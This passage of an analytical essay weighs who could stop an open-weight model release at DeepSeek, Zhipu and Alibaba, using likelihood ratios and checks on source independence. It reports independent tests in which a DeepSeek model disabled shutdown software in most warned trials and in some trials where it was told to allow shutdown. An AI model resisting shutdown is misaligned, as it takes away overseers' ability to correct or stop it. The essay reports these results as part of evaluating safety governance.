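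The mere existence of an ethics committee is much closer to the first example, because even a company that never intended to let its committee block anything would have to comply with the legal requirement described in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

DeepSeek's rule that its committee must approve some open-weight releases is better evidence, because the law doesn't clearly require approval at that point. The rule gives the committee formal authority, but it doesn't prove that a refusal would hold if Liang Wenfeng disagreed. If 60% of companies with an effective committee would publish such a rule, compared with 20% of companies with a powerless one, the likelihood ratio is 3. The rule would then raise the estimated probability that DeepSeek's committee is effective from, say, 20% to 43%.

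### When several records are really one

Researchers can multiply likelihood ratios only if each record adds information that the others don't. Suppose a company signs a safety commitment, the organiser publishes a report that lists the company as a signatory, and a newspaper covers both. If each record had a ratio of 3 when taken alone, multiplying them would give 27 and raise a 20% probability to 87%, even though all three records come from the same signing.

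Counting all three records separately would be a serious mistake. Once the company has signed, the organiser will list it and the newspaper will cover it whether or not anyone at the company can stop a model release. The two later records therefore have ratios of about 1, and the belief should rise only to 43%. The AIIA commitments are a real example. The alliance published them, CAICT reported on them and the Carnegie Endowment described them to foreign readers, but all three accounts are based on the same signatures. CAICT's report counts separately only where it adds new information, such as the practices that companies disclosed later.

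The coverage of DeepSeek's policy is an even clearer case. TMTPost published a short item about it at 21:38 on 3 December 2026, and National Business Daily published nearly the same text five minutes later. Both took it from the summary on DeepSeek's website, so these articles and any others copied from that summary count as one record.

Articles based on one source can also disagree on important points, as they do about this policy. Yicai Global writes that DeepSeek will not proceed with a release if it finds the risks unacceptable, which sounds like a duty. 凤凰网科技 writes that the company can pause the release, change the model version or remove the dangerous capability, which sounds like a set of options. Both could be fair summaries if DeepSeek must withhold the dangerous version but can choose how to fix it. Settling this requires reading DeepSeek's own wording, however many articles take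 each side.

Retelling can also make a source look stronger than it was. The South China Morning Post attributed its report that DeepSeek tests for frontier risks to "a person familiar with the matter". Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* attributed the same report to "unnamed sources". Someone who read only the second article might think several people had confirmed the tests.

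There are two separate sources for DeepSeek's June funding round. The first is The Information's report. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* and the Reuters summary both relay that report, so they count as one source. The second is the later registry entry for Liang's investor partnership, which counts separately because it would probably have looked different if The Information had been wrong.

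Shared authorship is harder to spot. In May 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) reported on a new AI guideline from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The drafters included Alibaba and DeepSeek. If Alibaba later published a safety policy that closely matched the guideline, the match would be poor evidence that an outside body had endorsed Alibaba's approach, because Alibaba's own staff may have helped write both.

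### A dangerous result the day before publication

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of its new flagship model at noon on Friday. On Thursday afternoon, an engineer testing the model without its safety filters finds that it can break into a water company's control systems with little human help. The developer has less than a day to decide whether to stop the release.

After noon on Friday, it will be too late to stop the release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was later withdrawn, but many copies remain in circulation.

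Independent testers are unlikely to help on Thursday, because they may not have the model yet. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A result like this might justify a delay, but Fangcun had only public access to the model, so its findings came too late to stop the release. DeepSeek could still use them to improve its next version.

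The government might not hear about the result either. The generative AI filing probably doesn't cover a release of weights. Geopolitechs reports that high-risk projects, including those with highly automated decision-making, must undergo a government-led expert review. An agent that can carry out cyberattacks might need this review, but it would normally happen much earlier in the project. No public rule clearly requires the engineer or the company to call a regulator on Thursday night. If officials found out, they could probably stop the upload by asking.

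So in all three companies the outcome depends mostly on whom the engineer tells.

### DeepSeek: the committee or Liang

At DeepSeek, the model's tier determines whether the committee has to be involved. The tier depends on how the model compares with its competitors in each risk area. If existing open-weight models were better at attacking water systems, the new model would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it once it had passed the applicable safety assessment. Public accounts of the policy don't identify who decides whether Thursday's result means the model fails that assessment.

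If the model is L2 or L3, the committee must approve releasing the weights. It would probably have done so before Thursday, since the launch is the next day. It is unclear whether a new test result cancels an earlier approval. The committee's members work at the company, so they could presumably meet that evening. But some are from the model and product teams and may want to launch on time. It is also unknown how the members would vote and how many votes it takes to refuse.

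The committee could choose an option between full cancellation and full release. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek must consider releasing L2 weights in stages. DeepSeek could launch the model in its app on Friday, with filters, and keep the weights on its own servers while it investigated.

Liang could almost certainly stop the upload if someone told him about the result. He controls nearly all the shareholder votes, and he reportedly delayed R2. Rambler, summarising Reuters, reports that R2 was late partly because the company's leadership had not given final approval. This suggests that DeepSeek had some kind of sign-off in 2025, even if it was unwritten.

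The outcome is harder to predict if the committee refuses a release that Liang wants. He could replace the managers on the committee or rewrite the policy, or the members might give in before he did either. But overruling a committee he had announced publicly could embarrass him, and senior researchers might threaten to leave. No public evidence shows who would win.

For an L2 or L3 model, the policy implies that someone must tell the committee about the result, since the committee oversees the whole process. But the policy includes no step for passing the result from the engineer to the committee, so an engineer who reports the problem to a product manager may have done everything the company asks.

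### Zhipu: a promise without a threshold

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, could probably cancel the upload with one message. If he refused, formally overruling him would take five of the nine directors, and getting them together before noon on Friday would be difficult. Liu Debing, the chairman, could instead phone Zhang and press him to cancel, which would be much faster and might work just as well.

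The Seoul commitments would require Zhipu to withhold the weights if it could not bring the model's risks below its own threshold for cyberattacks, but the company has not published a threshold. Zhang could tell the engineer that the model was still below it, and neither the engineer's family nor the South Korean government could check.

The signatories also promised to assign safety roles, so somebody at Zhipu should be responsible for receiving the result, but the company has not said who. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu credit for its incident-response arrangements, which may include a way to report problems urgently or may cover only models already in use.

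Zhipu may have a duty to tell investors if it cancels a launch, but this wouldn't help the engineer, because the announcement would come after the decision. The duty could even discourage a halt, since Zhang would expect the announcement to lower the share price.

Some of the records for Zhipu are not independent of each other, so together they make a weaker case than the same number of independent records would. WireScreen's report takes the founders' 30.2% shareholding from the prospectus, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. Zhang's signature on the superintelligence statement and the company's signature in Seoul are separate events, but both probably reflect the same leaders' concern about AI risk. The signatures make it more likely that Zhang would take the result seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if he didn't.

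### Alibaba: more people to tell

At Alibaba, the path a warning takes depends on which team finds the problem. An engineer who works on Qwen could report it up through the laboratory to its head, Zhou Jingren, who could probably hold the weights back. A report from an engineer in the group's security team has to be passed to another part of the company. Eddie Wu is the lowest-ranking executive known to have authority over both teams, so a dispute between them might have to go up to him.

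A warning is more likely to get lost in a longer chain. To use an invented figure, suppose each person has a 90% chance of passing the result on in time. If the message must go through three people, it has about a 73% chance of reaching the decider in time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An engineer who can tell the decider directly avoids this loss, and a good company would have an emergency route that skips the chain. A longer chain also has an advantage, because any manager along the way might delay the upload without waiting for Wu.

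Wu's 2023 announcement suggests that he would probably already know about a flagship launch. The board and the Alibaba Partnership could hardly act in time, and no public record suggests that the engineer would have to inform the technology ethics committee or the party committee.

The main gap is whether the security team has to agree before the laboratory publishes weights. If so, the engineer only needs to persuade their own boss to say no. Otherwise, the laboratory can ignore the security team's advice.

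The table grades each company's best evidence on the four levels set out at the start: a recorded halt with a named decider, a written rule, a general duty on the company, and ownership or presence.

| Company | Candidate decider | Best record | Strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ethics committee, for L2 and L3 weights | December 2026 policy | Written rule, with no known use | A clause that lets Liang overrule the committee, or a release that it had refused |
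| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Reported delay of R2, supported by his voting control | Just short of a recorded halt, because the report is second-hand and concerns quality | A release that went ahead against his wishes |
| Zhipu | Zhang Peng | His post as chief executive, alongside the company's Seoul promise | General duty on the company, presence for Zhang himself | A safety framework that gives the decision to someone else |
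| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, or Zhou Jingren for routine models | Their posts, and Wu's 2023 announcement | Presence | A release procedure that gives the security team or ethics committee the final say |

### Why "the founder decides" and "the Party decides" explain too much

The assumption that the founder decides everything may often be right at DeepSeek, but it is hard to test. Someone who assumes this can explain a withheld model by saying that Liang stopped it and a published one by saying that he allowed it. Because the assumption fits both outcomes equally well, neither supports it. Useful evidence would be something the assumption makes unlikely, such as a release that Liang had publicly opposed.

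Even a founder with complete control can't stop a release over a test result he hasn't heard about. The assumption that a founder can stop a release is also weak for Zhipu, where no founder has a majority of the votes, and for Alibaba, whose best-known founder has left management.

People make the same mistake about the Communist Party. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) says China's leaders seemed surprised by Chinese developers' success after R1 came out. That would be a little odd if party officials had been carefully reviewing DeepSeek's models before publication. This is only weak evidence against such reviews, since officials could have known about R1 without expecting it to attract worldwide attention.

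The Party may also not want to stop the release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* (Webster 2026) points out that observers have speculated since January 2025 that the government would eventually force Chinese AI to become more closed, yet the open releases have continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Stanford HAI warns that the government's support for open weights is not guaranteed to continue. But anyone who counts on the Party to stop Friday's upload is assuming that officials would hear about the result, understand it and make an exception to their current policy within a day.

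### How much silence should count

A company may have controls over releases even if it hasn't described any. In December 2025 Transformer criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without reporting any safety tests, but acknowledged that the company might have run them privately. The *South China Morning Post*'s source had said less than three months earlier that DeepSeek did run such tests, but nobody outside the company knows whether it ran them on V3.2.

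Low transparency scores need the same caution. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data, although the company obviously acquires such data and the report quotes some of what it has said about it. The zero means that DeepSeek has disclosed too little, and a zero for safety governance could also reflect too little disclosure.

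Western developers show that a company can halt its work without clear documents. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. Yet OpenAI, one of the twelve, paused training in 2026.

DeepSeek's committee is perhaps the best example of a body that existed before there was any public record of it. DeepSeek announced on 3 December 2026 that it had already set the committee up, but an outsider looking for it the day before would have found nothing. The gap may have been short, as Yicai Global calls the committee newly established.

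A likelihood ratio can also be calculated for finding no record of a halt. In the earlier example, researchers would find a record at 30% of companies whose committee had a veto and 1% of the others, so they would find nothing at 70% and 99% respectively. That gives a ratio of about 0.71, so finding nothing should lower a 20% belief that a company's committee had a veto to about 15%.

A missing document is stronger evidence when the company had a strong reason to publish it. Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of signatories with a working procedure for halting releases would have published a framework by mid-2026, compared with 10% of those without. The missing framework would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and would lower a 50% belief that Zhipu has such a procedure to about 31%. Alibaba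 never promised to publish a framework by a certain date, so the lack of one is weaker evidence that it has no such procedure.
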